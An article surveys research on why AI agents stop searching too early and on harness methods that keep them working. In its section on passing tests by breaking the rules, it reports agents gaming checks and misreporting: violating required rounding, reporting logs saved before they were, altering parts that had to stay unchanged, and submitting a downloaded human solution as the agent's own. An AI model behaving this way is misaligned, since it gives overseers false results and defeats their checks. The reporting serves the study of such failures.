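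Without instructions to ask or abstain, models often diagnosed too early and rarely requested more information. These early diagnoses were less accurate than diagnoses made at the right time. Telling the models to diagnose only with sufficient evidence reduced premature diagnoses but increased missed diagnoses, in which a model declined to diagnose a patient whose notes contained enough information. Even with such a prompt and the complete note, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient.

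Presacan and colleagues conclude that these prompts shift errors without solving the underlying problem. The prompts made models more reluctant to diagnose but did little to help them tell sufficient notes from insufficient ones. Whether this shift is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A wrong psychiatric diagnosis can lead to the wrong medication, while a missed one can leave a seriously ill patient untreated.

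### How the three settings differ

In the shopping runs, the agent submits an acceptable product, and nothing it has seen contradicts the choice. But it can usually tell how much it hasn't seen, because the site displays the number of results or pages. A harness can therefore require the agent to cover all of a finite list, as CAVEAT-Harness does.

A research agent has no such list, so it can't determine how many relevant sources remain or whether one of them contradicts a claim it has accepted. It can still record what each conclusion is based on, so that a later correction doesn't require starting again. DeepRewind's approach suits research, but it works only while the agent keeps searching.

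Doctors, by contrast, can often name the evidence they're missing. For example, a particular scan or blood test may distinguish two plausible diagnoses. An agent can ask whether any available test could change its answer, and stop when none could. Requesting every test would be a poor policy, because tests can be slow, expensive or risky and some patients need treatment quickly. Feng and colleagues' benchmark leaves out these drawbacks, so it makes waiting for more evidence look better than it often is.

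Only the shopping failures closely fit the definition of premature commitment as submitting an acceptable candidate when a better one was within reach. In the research and diagnosis failures, the agent mostly acted on too little evidence, and its candidate was often wrong. But a shopping failure can also involve too little evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra chose products by an incomplete price. The full price appeared only on each product's own page, so opening every page of search results would not have revealed it.

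## Why models settle early

Researchers have proposed several causes of early settling: the rewards used in training, agents' poor judgment of their own work and time, a loss of variety during training, and the order in which a model processes information. Each would make agents stop too soon, so early stops alone can't show which one is responsible. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a suspected cause and measure whether behaviour changes.

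### Rewards that end at a pass

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly attempts tasks and high-scoring attempts become more likely. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the 92-millisecond duplicate finder gets the same score as the 11-millisecond one. Once the agent has a correct candidate, further search can't raise its score but can lower it. If continuing breaks the candidate in 2% of runs, the average score falls from 1 to 0.98, even if the program becomes eight times as fast in the other 98%.

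The same reward could encourage rechecking. If hidden tests determine the score, an agent benefits from making sure its patch is correct but not from writing a second correct patch. This would fit the runs that Yang and colleagues studied, in which agents kept testing after a pass and usually submitted the patch they already had.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts at each task and gives each attempt the weight

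(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

When every attempt passes, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing more from that task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained only on whether its final answer was correct. Its performance levelled off below that of a smaller published agent. The reward carried no direct information about when to search again or when the evidence was sufficient. But the plateau doesn't show that the agent stopped searching too soon, because plateaus can have many causes.

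The closest direct evidence comes from training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settled for kernels that were correct but trivial, a behavior it calls *lazy optimization*. In one example, the model rewrote a simple summation and left the slow parts alone. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the running time, compared with 86% for a better solution.

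The original reward for a correct kernel was 1 plus its speedup over a reference program, with the speedup capped at 3. A kernel that only matched the reference earned 2, and one that ran 1.2 times as fast earned 2.2, just 10% more. During training, the share of kernels at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps.

Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training. Correcting the instability made training smoother but didn't raise the plateau. They then added a reward for the share of running time that the new kernel covered, and discarded most training samples in which that share was small. The stricter measure rose substantially. These are the results on the middle of the benchmark's three levels:

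| Model | Correct and at least as fast | Correct and at least 1.2 times as fast | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton, rewarded for correctness only | 30.6% | 9.2% | 30% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 64% |
| Dr. Kernel-8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 61% |

Even with the new reward, reinforcement learning increased small gains more than large ones, as the last column shows. The experiment is good evidence that rewards and training samples affect how ambitious a model's candidates are. It doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding only passing, because the original reward also included speed, and it didn't measure when the model stopped.

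*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on task success narrows exploration. It placed agents in three text-based worlds of household chores, science experiments and crafting, and gave them up to 100 steps to explore without a task. It measured *exploration checkpoint coverage*, the share of a world's listed locations, objects and possible actions that the agent discovers. Software compiles the list from the world's internal state and checks each discovery by matching text, so no model has to judge the result.

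Ordinary GRPO training on tasks lowered coverage. Ye and colleagues then tried a mixture, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt, and used coverage as the reward for exploring:

| Measure, averaged over the three worlds | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before training | 22.2% | 28.5% |
| Coverage after task-only training | 12.6% | 18.8% |
| Task success after task-only training | 68.4% | 73.9% |
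| Task success after mixed training | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Task success after mixed training, with time to explore first | 73.1% | 79.5% |

Coverage may have fallen partly because the model was trained only to complete tasks and had none to complete. In one bedroom, the task-trained model typed "done" as its first move. The success rates are better evidence, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Mixed training also cut repeated actions in failed runs from 63.4% to 24.9%. But exploration had to remain a small part of training. On the household tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 90.5% of the time with the five-to-one mixture, 84.6% with task training alone and 49.7% with exploration training alone.

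Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% of the checkpoints without this special training, so the way developers train capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to narrow exploration. The tasks also allowed only success or failure, so an agent could not submit an acceptable but inferior result.

The idea that a pass reward teaches agents to stop at the first passing candidate is therefore still a hypothesis. Neither experiment compared agents trained on passes with agents trained on the quality of their final result. If both groups stopped equally early, the hypothesis would lose support.

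### Misjudging the candidate and the time left

An agent deciding whether to continue has to estimate how good its candidate is and what it could achieve in the remaining time. If it judges a wrong patch to be correct, it has no reason to look for another. If it has 40 minutes left and estimates that a 10-minute rewrite will take an hour, it won't try the rewrite.

Agents do overrate their work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent running on the same model to estimate the chance that each patch was correct. The average estimates were far above the true success rates:

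| Model | Estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing a finished patch may make a model more confident that it succeeded. When Claude Opus 4.5 assessed runs that were three quarters complete, its estimates of success averaged only 17%, below the true rate. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. But the instructions for assessing finished patches were different, so the patch may not explain the whole increase in confidence.

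Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence in correct and incorrect patches by almost the same amount, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart. An agent that used such estimates to decide when to stop would also be less confident in work that was already right.

Overconfidence could explain why agents submit false passes, but it explains inferior results less well. The agent with the 92-millisecond program can be right that its program meets the limit.

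Agents also judge time poorly. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models' estimates of how long multi-step tasks would take were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10, and GPT-4o afterwards reported spending 30 seconds on tasks that ran for ten minutes. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 222 tasks and found that their forecasts were mostly too high. An agent that overestimates how long work will take may reject alternatives it could easily have tried, as the agents in the research case studies perhaps did.

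Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work for the full length of a requested time, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. On the longest request for each task, Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 5.0 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.1 times for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the gap between Fable and Astra remained after the researchers swapped the two models' harnesses, so it came mainly from the models.

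Bad timekeeping doesn't fully explain why agents stop early. All the agents could check a clock, and Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. Its stops seem to have depended more on whether the task looked finished than on how much time was left. GPT-6 Astra kept time well, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up instead of improving the result.

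Some agents also keep working on a failing approach because they misread its results. One agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) described its system as strong when the system scored about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. Testing whether such misjudgments cause early settling would require correcting an agent's estimates and checking whether it then searches further.

### Less variety after training

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may encourage early settling by making a model's answers more alike. If a second attempt will probably resemble the first, the expected gain from making it is small, so stopping early could even be sensible for such a model.

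*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced this loss through 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published every stage of its training. Each version gave 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task. The researchers converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the average distance between them.

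The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the raw model's variety, and the ordinary assistant kept 34%. On a set of school maths problems, the reasoning model's 16 answers were only as varied as 1.3 completely different answers. Most of the reasoning model's loss of variety came when it learned to imitate examples from two other models. Versions trained from the raw model with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% on average. In this model family, imitating examples seems to have narrowed the answers more than reinforcement learning did.

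Part of the loss of variety is desirable, because training removes wrong answers. Among correct answers only, the loss was 83% as large as among all answers on an instruction-following test, but 38% as large on a programming test. Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the reasoning model's written reasoning, which made it less accurate but did not restore the variety.

These results come from single answers to prompts, so they don't show how widely an agent searches over hours. Some agents also have more variety available than they use. In the programming contest studied by Cai and colleagues, separate runs of GPT-5.6-terra reached five different idea basins, while a single run mostly stayed in one. Lost variety alone would have made the separate runs alike too, so something about continuing from earlier work must also keep an agent near its first idea. To test whether lost variety contributes,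 researchers could give the same search task to versions of Olmo 3 with more and less variety. If they settled equally early, lost variety would be an unlikely cause.

### The order of internal processing

Another possible explanation is the order in which the model processes information. A language model passes information through a stack of layers and produces each token after the final layer. If early layers favour an option, information that appears only in later layers may come too late to affect the choice.

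*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) looked for this pattern in the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of its 259,560 possible combinations work. Within 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. Llama-3.1-8B discovered 9, Llama-3.1-70B 25, GPT-4o 35 and the reasoning model o1 177.

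Players can choose elements they have rarely used, to reduce uncertainty, or elements likely to lead to many others. Pan and colleagues call the second quality *empowerment*. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Most of the models gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. When the models' choices were made more random, they tried more new combinations, but most of these failed.

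To look inside the two Llama models, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder* on each layer. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct the layer's activity from a set of internal units, ideally with few active at once, so that individual units are easier to interpret. They then searched each layer for the units that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choice:

| Quantity | Layer with the best match, Llama-3.1-70B | Layer with the best match, Llama-3.1-8B |
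|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2 | 7 |
| Choice | 1 | 15 |
| Empowerment | 72 | 22 |

In both models, the best match for the choice came before the best match for empowerment. Pan and colleagues conclude that the models decide too early, before processing which elements would be most useful later.

They also switched off individual units. Without the empowerment unit, Llama-3.1-70B relied on empowerment even less, so that unit influences its choices. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decision is final in the first layer. An early match may only show that the model is leaning towards the elements it has used least. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the empowerment unit had little effect. Switching off the 70B model's uncertainty unit made most of its moves invalid, which suggests that the unit helps the model follow the game at all. No experiment changed the order of processing,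 and the researchers acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

The explanation may also apply less to current agents, which usually write out their reasoning before they act. Each new token starts another pass through the layers, so a model can write down a consideration that emerges in the later layers and use it from the start of the next pass. Pan and colleagues found that DeepSeek's reasoning model went over combinations and past attempts at greater length than GPT-4o and discovered about as many elements as people did.

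More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent early settling. It made most models in Feng and colleagues' medical tests diagnose sooner. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that reasoning models often recheck and reword an answer that is already correct, so a model can think for a long time after it has settled.

### Similar hidden states across runs

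Mehta and Datta used a model's internal activity to study when an agent's behaviour becomes stable. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers, and measured how similar the states were across the ten runs. They call high similarity *representational commitment*. Because this measure compares separate runs, it can't show a single run settling on an answer.

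Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at the fourth step varied less in run length. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences between questions. This result came from a scan of 55 combinations of step and layer, but it survived a correction for the number of tests. The same pattern appeared in two other models and a second set of questions.

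A simpler explanation for much of the correlation is that runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. When Mehta and Datta controlled for that text, they detected no link between hidden states and stability. The original correlation was strong on easy questions (−0.57) but absent on hard ones (−0.02), where premature settling would probably matter more.

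The measure also can't distinguish settling on a correct answer from settling on a wrong one. Average similarity was 0.90 for 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for 21 that it answered consistently but usually got wrong, and the two groups overlapped. The measure can't show whether runs settled too soon, either.

Mehta and Datta then intervened by telling the agent, after its third step, to commit to one strategy and not start over. Other runs received neutral text of the same length or no extra text. The instruction reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with the neutral text, but the 15% reduction compared with no extra text was not statistically reliable. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no extra text.

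The neutral text also made the hidden states more similar without making behaviour more stable, so similarity alone doesn't produce stability. The ordinary agent consistently got four questions wrong, and it still got all four wrong when instructed to commit, so the instruction can make an agent more consistent without correcting its mistakes.

### Which explanations have causal support

The reward explanation has the best causal support. In one experiment, changing the training made models write more ambitious kernels, and in another it made them succeed at more tasks in unfamiliar worlds. But neither experiment tested whether models submit the first candidate that passes.

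The Olmo 3 comparison is good evidence that post-training reduces variety, but whether lower variety leads to early stopping is untested. Switching off units in Llama-3.1-70B shows that those units affect how it plays, while the claim about processing order rests on correlations. Mehta and Datta's prompt experiment shows that wording can change how consistently an agent behaves. It doesn't explain why agents settle early without being prompted to. Poor calibration is consistent with early stopping, but none of the studies tested whether correcting an agent's estimates changes how long it searches.

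Several causes may operate together. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats overconfidence and uniform output as related failures of calibration, and cites evidence that right-or-wrong rewards make calibration worse. Rewarding an agent for passing could then encourage early stopping both directly and by making the agent too confident in its candidate. The paper presents its framework as a way to diagnose failures, not as proof of a common cause.

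## Rules and prompts that keep an agent working

An operator can keep an agent working without knowing why it stops early. The simplest way is to ask for more work in a prompt and let the agent decide when it has done enough. The operator can also show the agent how much budget is left, so that it makes that decision with better information. Or the operator can take the decision away from the agent by setting the harness to continue the run until some condition holds.

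### Asking in a prompt

Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, first tried prompting. Their agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to find a better formula for how much land burns in each part of the world, using inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. The ordinary prompt already required the agent to reproduce the existing formula's results, check each new formula region by region and keep logs. A second version added a paragraph asking the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields.

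With the extra paragraph in its prompt, the agent combined several mechanisms earlier than before, but it still stopped after one shallow pass, and its results were no better. Srinivasan and Paragiri point out that an opening prompt has no further effect once the agent has ended its run. But this was a weak test of whether a prompt can make an agent persist, because the paragraph asked for different ideas rather than more work. Asking directly for more work isn't reliable either. Claude Fable 5.1 usually stopped early in the longest AgentTime runs, even though it was told to work for the full time.

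A prompt can also come later, when the agent proposes an answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using web-search agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each time the agent proposed an answer, the software told it that it still had tool budget and should look at more sources before concluding. Accuracy rose, then levelled off. The agent could still end the run by declining to use any tool five times in a row.

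### Showing the agent its budget

One reason for the plateau may be that agents don't take their budget into account. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Liu and colleagues gave a plain agent separate limits on searches and page visits. It made 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, and its accuracy rose only from 10.5% to 12.6%.

After every tool result, Budget Tracker adds a line listing the budget used and the budget left. With a limit of 10 per tool, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the plain agent with a limit of 100, and each question cost 6.8 cents instead of 9.9. The tracker also gives advice for each budget level, such as sending three to five varied queries at once when at least 70% is left and one narrow query when less than 30% is left. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing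 the budget from the effect of the advice.

A budget tracker can also help an agent that would otherwise run out of tool calls. On SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 tool calls per task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview fixed 36.8% of the bugs without the tracker and 55.4% with it. It made about 46 calls either way, so the tracker probably helped it finish a patch in time rather than work longer.

BATS, a larger system from the same researchers, adds a plan and a review. The plan is a checklist with branches for alternative leads, and it keeps failed steps so that the agent doesn't repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, the review goes through the question's requirements one at a time and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. It then makes one of three decisions:

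- *success*, if the answer satisfies every requirement;
- *continue*, if a few requirements remain unverified, the line of research looks sound and there is enough budget to pursue it;
- *pivot*, if the evidence contradicts the answer, repeated searches have failed, or too little budget remains to repair the current approach.

One experiment ended each run at the first answer that passed this review. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 Chinese-language questions, the plain agent's accuracy was 30.7% at every limit of 30 or more, and it hardly ever opened a page. BATS's accuracy rose from 29.8% with a limit of 3 per tool to 37.4% with a limit of 200, a gain of about 22 questions, and it used both tools more as the limit grew. A nearly identical setup scored 39.1% with a limit of 100, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

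BATS did better still when it didn't stop at the first answer that passed. The full version starts a new attempt after every success and continues until one of its budgets runs out, and a judge model then picks one of the verified answers. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 per tool:

| Question set | Plain agent | BATS, stopping at the first verified answer | BATS, continuing |
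|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.6% | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 31.5% | 39.1% | 46.0% |
| HLE-Search | 20.5% | 23.0% | 27.0% |

The last two columns show unusually directly that an agent loses 4 to 7 points of accuracy by accepting its first passing candidate. Each question has one right answer, so the gain must come from replacing wrong answers rather than improving acceptable ones. The full version cost about $1.10 per BrowseComp question, roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent.

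### Overstating the time left

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an agent false information about its budget. The system they used writes up to 15 candidate machine-learning programs at each step and cannot train them all. A separate agent runs small pilot experiments on two candidates and summarises the evidence, and a model then predicts which candidate will turn out better. The pilot agent had five minutes and a graphics processor, but it often submitted its findings with much of that time unused. When the software prompted it for more experiments, it mostly adjusted the settings of earlier ones.

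The researchers made two changes. They told the agent it had 2,700 seconds when it actually had 300. They also had a second model read the findings after each submission and either propose the most informative next experiment or rule that the evidence was sufficient. The loop ended when the second model ruled the evidence sufficient, when fewer than 60 real seconds remained, or after 30 experiments.

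In a test on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, with GPT-5 as the model, the complete system picked the better candidate 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the agent was given a truthful time limit, it ran fewer and shorter experiments and its picks were less accurate. Without the second model, it ran more experiments, but they were shorter and accuracy also fell. In full 24-hour research runs, the pilot experiments raised the system's average score from 0.684 to 0.729, but no version of those runs used a truthful time limit, so they don't show how much overstating the limit contributed.

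The deception causes problems that this accuracy test doesn't measure. An agent that expects 45 minutes may start a ten-minute experiment. The software enforces the real limit only after the current tool calls finish, so one long experiment can overrun the whole budget. The agent also can't set aside time for a final check if it doesn't know when the run will end. If the false clock counted down from 2,700 seconds, an agent with 30 real seconds left would see 2,430, and the Budget Tracker's advice would be to search broadly.

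The trick may also stop working. An agent that can run code can usually check a clock, and a model that learns its deadlines are false has reason to ignore the true ones. That would undermine methods like BATS, which depend on the agent believing the numbers it is given. Whether models would learn this is untested, but an operator can avoid the risk by being honest. The second model can send the agent back to work without lying about the time, or the operator can actually give it more time. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours, though the extra time used much more compute.

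### Refusing every early stop

A harness can block every attempt to stop early. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used such a stop hook on 25 tasks in speeding up or compressing the software used to train and run AI models. Six models each attempted every task once, with 12 or 24 hours per run. The agents could submit many times and received scores from hidden tests. Only the best valid score counted, so further work couldn't lower a result.

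The researchers describe three runs in which the agent declared its work complete and then improved it after the hook's prompt:

| Model | Task | Score when the agent declared completion | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | SageAttention | 365.43 | 456.03 | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Training an image generator | 40.81 | 46.53 | 14.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mixture-of-experts calculation | 219.28 | 235.19 | 7.3% |

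DeepSeek's gain came from loading data in parallel with training, a standard technique that had been available all along. These runs show that an agent can be wrong when it declares its work complete, but they can't show how often, because Hu and colleagues selected them. The study also has no runs without the hook.

The results across all 150 runs are less dramatic. The best score improved during the second half of the budget in 135 runs, but the median gain was only 3.05% among runs that had scored anything in the first half. The gain exceeded 10% in 33 runs. Many of these agents may never have tried to stop, so the figures measure how much scores can improve in long runs rather than the effect of the hook.

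Long runs mattered most on large tasks. Hu and colleagues compared one full-length run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on six tasks. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's performance on single calculations, but only 77.3% on complete training or serving systems. This agrees with the AutoLab and FrontierSWE results, where shorter runs did well on small tasks and badly on large ones.

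*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar rule on machine-learning competitions. Its agent, Malena, works in one session for 24 hours. Whenever Malena ends its turn, the harness sends a short prompt to continue, and the agent can ask a tool how much time is left. The researchers compared it with four harnesses that repeatedly started new sessions and chose which earlier solution, if any, each new session should build on. With GLM 5.2 as the model, the single session won medals more often than any of the four. Its average ranking against human competitors was also higher, but the lead over two of the harnesses was within the margin of error.

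The single session was also better at picking its best work. The submission it chose ranked an average of 1.9 percentile points below the best it had produced, compared with 6.8 points for a harness whose sessions were independent. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because the agent used the same validation method throughout, which made its scores comparable.

Malena's results improved quickly for a few hours and levelled off after five to ten hours, with later gains coming mostly in occasional jumps. Towards the end of a run, the agent shifted more of its effort to combining the predictions of several models. It could check the time, so it may have been responding to the deadline, but any search that explores first and refines later would follow the same pattern. The model usage for a run cost about $12, while 24 hours on the GPU would cost $24 to $85 depending on the provider. Most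 of the cost of running the agent is therefore hardware, which the operator pays for whether or not the agent is making progress.

### Passing tests by breaking the rules

Repeatedly prompting an agent for a higher score also gives it more chances to raise the score illegitimately. To guard against this, Infrathon uses GPT-6.1 Sol to check each submission against the task's instructions before any hidden test and reject those that violate them.

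In one task, both Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek added up numbers before rounding them, although the instructions required rounding first. Their errors on the public tests were less than 40% of the permitted amount, so those tests did not reveal the mistake. On other tasks, DeepSeek's program reported its logs as saved before the required write to disk had finished, and GLM replaced part of a model that had to stay unchanged. In a video-compression task, Claude downloaded the weights of a human-designed solution and submitted them as its own. The reviewer rejected all five submissions. In the test-related cases, the agents then corrected their solutions or went back to earlier versions.

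Without that review, a stop hook on these tasks could have led the agent to spend extra hours producing violations that scored better. But the examples don't include the reviewer's error rates, so the reviewer may have missed other violations or rejected some legitimate work.

### Refusing only weak stops

Srinivasan and Paragiri's other method is more selective. After the prompt failed, they put the agent inside a control loop that can accept or refuse its stop:

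1. A monitoring program starts the agent and controls its terminal, so it can send instructions at any time.
2. The monitor waits until an experiment has ended and its result files are complete.
3. It sends a short summary of the evidence to a judge, another instance of GPT-5.5.
4. The judge reports whether the run has met its *contract*, the written rules on inputs, evaluation and stopping. It also classifies the candidate and recommends whether to intervene.
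5. The monitor stays quiet, sends a correction or reopens the run.
6. The run ends only when the monitor records a final status. The agent's own final report doesn't end it.

The loop most often handled agents that had gone idle believing they were finished. In one run, the agent tried to stop with a formula whose score was within noise of the original's, and the loop made it continue. In another, the loop rejected a state that looked finished and made the agent test combinations it hadn't tried. None was good enough, and the run ended with the original formula as its answer.

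The task itself may explain the second outcome. The original formula predicts too much fire in several regions that rarely burn, but lowering those predictions also lowers them in boreal forests, which do burn. To separate the two kinds of region, a formula might need data on lightning, wind, land use or fires that people start. The agent wasn't allowed to use any of these, and more searching couldn't supply the missing information. The extra pass was still somewhat useful because it recorded which combinations fail.

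The loop can also override the agent's choice. In one run, the agent had two formulas with overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference well within noise. The first lowered accuracy in a boreal region by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. An agent choosing by overall score would have submitted the first, but the loop accepted the second.

The evidence for this loop is thin. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe individual runs and report no average effect, and one of their strongest formulas came from a run without the loop. They argue that the judge is impartial because it didn't produce the candidate, but it runs on the same model as the agent. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a second agent running on the same model as the first also greatly overrated finished patches. The judge's main advantages may be that it receives results for each region and runs after the agent has stopped.

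### Agents that search on uselessly

All of these methods are meant for agents that stop too soon. Some agents instead keep going too long, and a harness that refuses to let them stop will make this worse. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) describes a search agent that had to identify a city through a chain of clues about the California gold rush. The agent used all ten of its rounds, alternated between two ways of framing the question, never got past the first clue and gave a wrong answer.

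They built a rule that ends such searches, using two measurements. The first is how similar the latest query is to recent ones, calculated as

words in both queries / distinct words in either query

The queries "cheap flights Yellowstone August" and "cheap flights Yellowstone July" share three of their five distinct words, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Novelty is the share of retrieved passages that the agent hasn't seen before. If similarity is high and novelty is low for several rounds in a row, the software stops the search and makes the agent answer from what it has found.

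Requiring both signals is sensible, because a query similar to the last one can still return new passages, and a new query that returns passages the agent has already seen may be the start of a new line of search.

Kausik and colleagues compared the rule with a model that judged for itself whether the search had stalled. These are the results for one search agent on questions about code, relative to the same agent with neither:

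| What decides that the search has stalled | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed rule | +16.2 points | −39.0% |
| A model with a cautious prompt | −3.3 points | +159.0% |
| A model with a neutral prompt | −5.0 points | −56.4% |

With the cautious prompt, the model let the search repeat itself, and with the neutral prompt it ended the search too soon. The fixed rule's gain in accuracy is surprisingly large for a method that only ends searches. Making the agent write an answer from the evidence it had gathered may have helped as much as stopping it. The average gain across three agents was 6.9 points on these questions, and 1.1 and 2.8 points on two other sets. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model, and newer models may be better at recognizing when they are stuck.

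In the same study, an agent had to find out who performed at a birthday concert. It ran one search, read five passages and declared the question unanswerable. A harness should have refused to let it stop there, because one query is very little evidence that further searches would find nothing useful.

### Signals that separate useful work from waste

As in the AutoLab runs, neither unused budget nor a long stretch without improvement is enough to decide whether to let the agent stop. In 51 of Infrathon's 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without one. In 29 of these, the new score was more than 1% higher. Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 on the video-compression task for almost seven hours, then reached 8.58.

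The amount of activity is also a poor signal. On one Infrathon task, GLM took 1,715 actions and Qwen took 884, but Qwen's program was 2.5 times as fast. On another, Qwen compared 20 configurations before it found that every trial had run the same cached code. A harness that counted attempts would have recorded 20, even though the agent had tested only one.

A better reason to keep an agent from stopping is that a specific next step could change its submission. In Foster and colleagues' system, a second model must name such an experiment or let the agent finish. The fire-model loop sent the agent back to combinations it hadn't tried, and BATS continues when a requirement is still unverified and the budget allows a check. When a reference score exists, the gap between it and the current score is also informative, as the headroom controller showed.

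After a refusal, the harness can check whether the extra work produced anything new, such as a different candidate, an unseen source or a test that ran the changed code. If the agent only rechecks the same patch, more refusals probably won't help. The rule that submits a patch after two unchanged passes rests on the same reasoning. A stop hook could therefore refuse once, then accept the next stop if the agent has found no new evidence or candidate. None of these studies tested that combination, and it could end runs like Qwen's too early, so an operator might allow several refusals when a breakthrough would be valuable.

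The reservation-value rule implies that the number of refusals should also depend on how much an improvement is worth. The Infrathon runs took more than 10,000 GPU hours in total, but a 7.3% gain in a calculation that runs on thousands of processors could quickly save more processor time than an extra day of search uses.

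## Making agents produce and compare alternatives

An agent that keeps working may spend all the extra time on its first idea. To get a real comparison, an operator can have one agent, or several, follow a set procedure:

1. Generate several candidates that use different methods.
2. Check each candidate against the requirements.
3. Compare the ones that pass on something the threshold did not measure.
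4. Submit the best one.

For the duplicate finder, the agent might write one program that compares every pair of records, one that uses a hash table and one that sorts the records first. It would discard any program that misses a known duplicate or takes 100 milliseconds or more, then time the rest on a list twice as long. On the longer list, the hash table would be clearly faster than pairwise comparison, though both took less than 100 milliseconds on the original list.

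Producing alternatives and comparing them can each fail. If all the candidates use the same idea, comparing them reveals little, and measuring them more carefully doesn't solve that problem. In BioDesignBench, enforced evaluation did not improve the protein designs.

The check may pass a wrong candidate, and it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar candidates. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem. The errors were so correlated that the eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

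The comparison may be too noisy to identify the better candidate, or it may favor a candidate because of a fault, such as skipping records. An agent that doesn't save each working version can also lose its best candidate before submitting it.

### Getting different candidates

The simplest method is to run the agent several times from scratch and pool the results, which also helped on some tasks in "Failing to Explore". In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. A single run fixed 67.0% of the bugs, and 79.0% were fixed by at least one of eight runs. Sixteen runs raised that to only 79.2%, or one more bug, so running the same model again seldom helps with a bug it has already failed to fix eight times.

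Different models miss different bugs. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026), the best single system fixed 396 of the same 500 bugs, while the combined patches of many systems included fixes for 443. Repeated answers from one model can vary much less. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a Qwen3.6-35B model answered difficult multiple-choice science questions five times each. All five answers were the same for 87.5% of the questions, so even perfect selection among them would have added only 3 percentage points.

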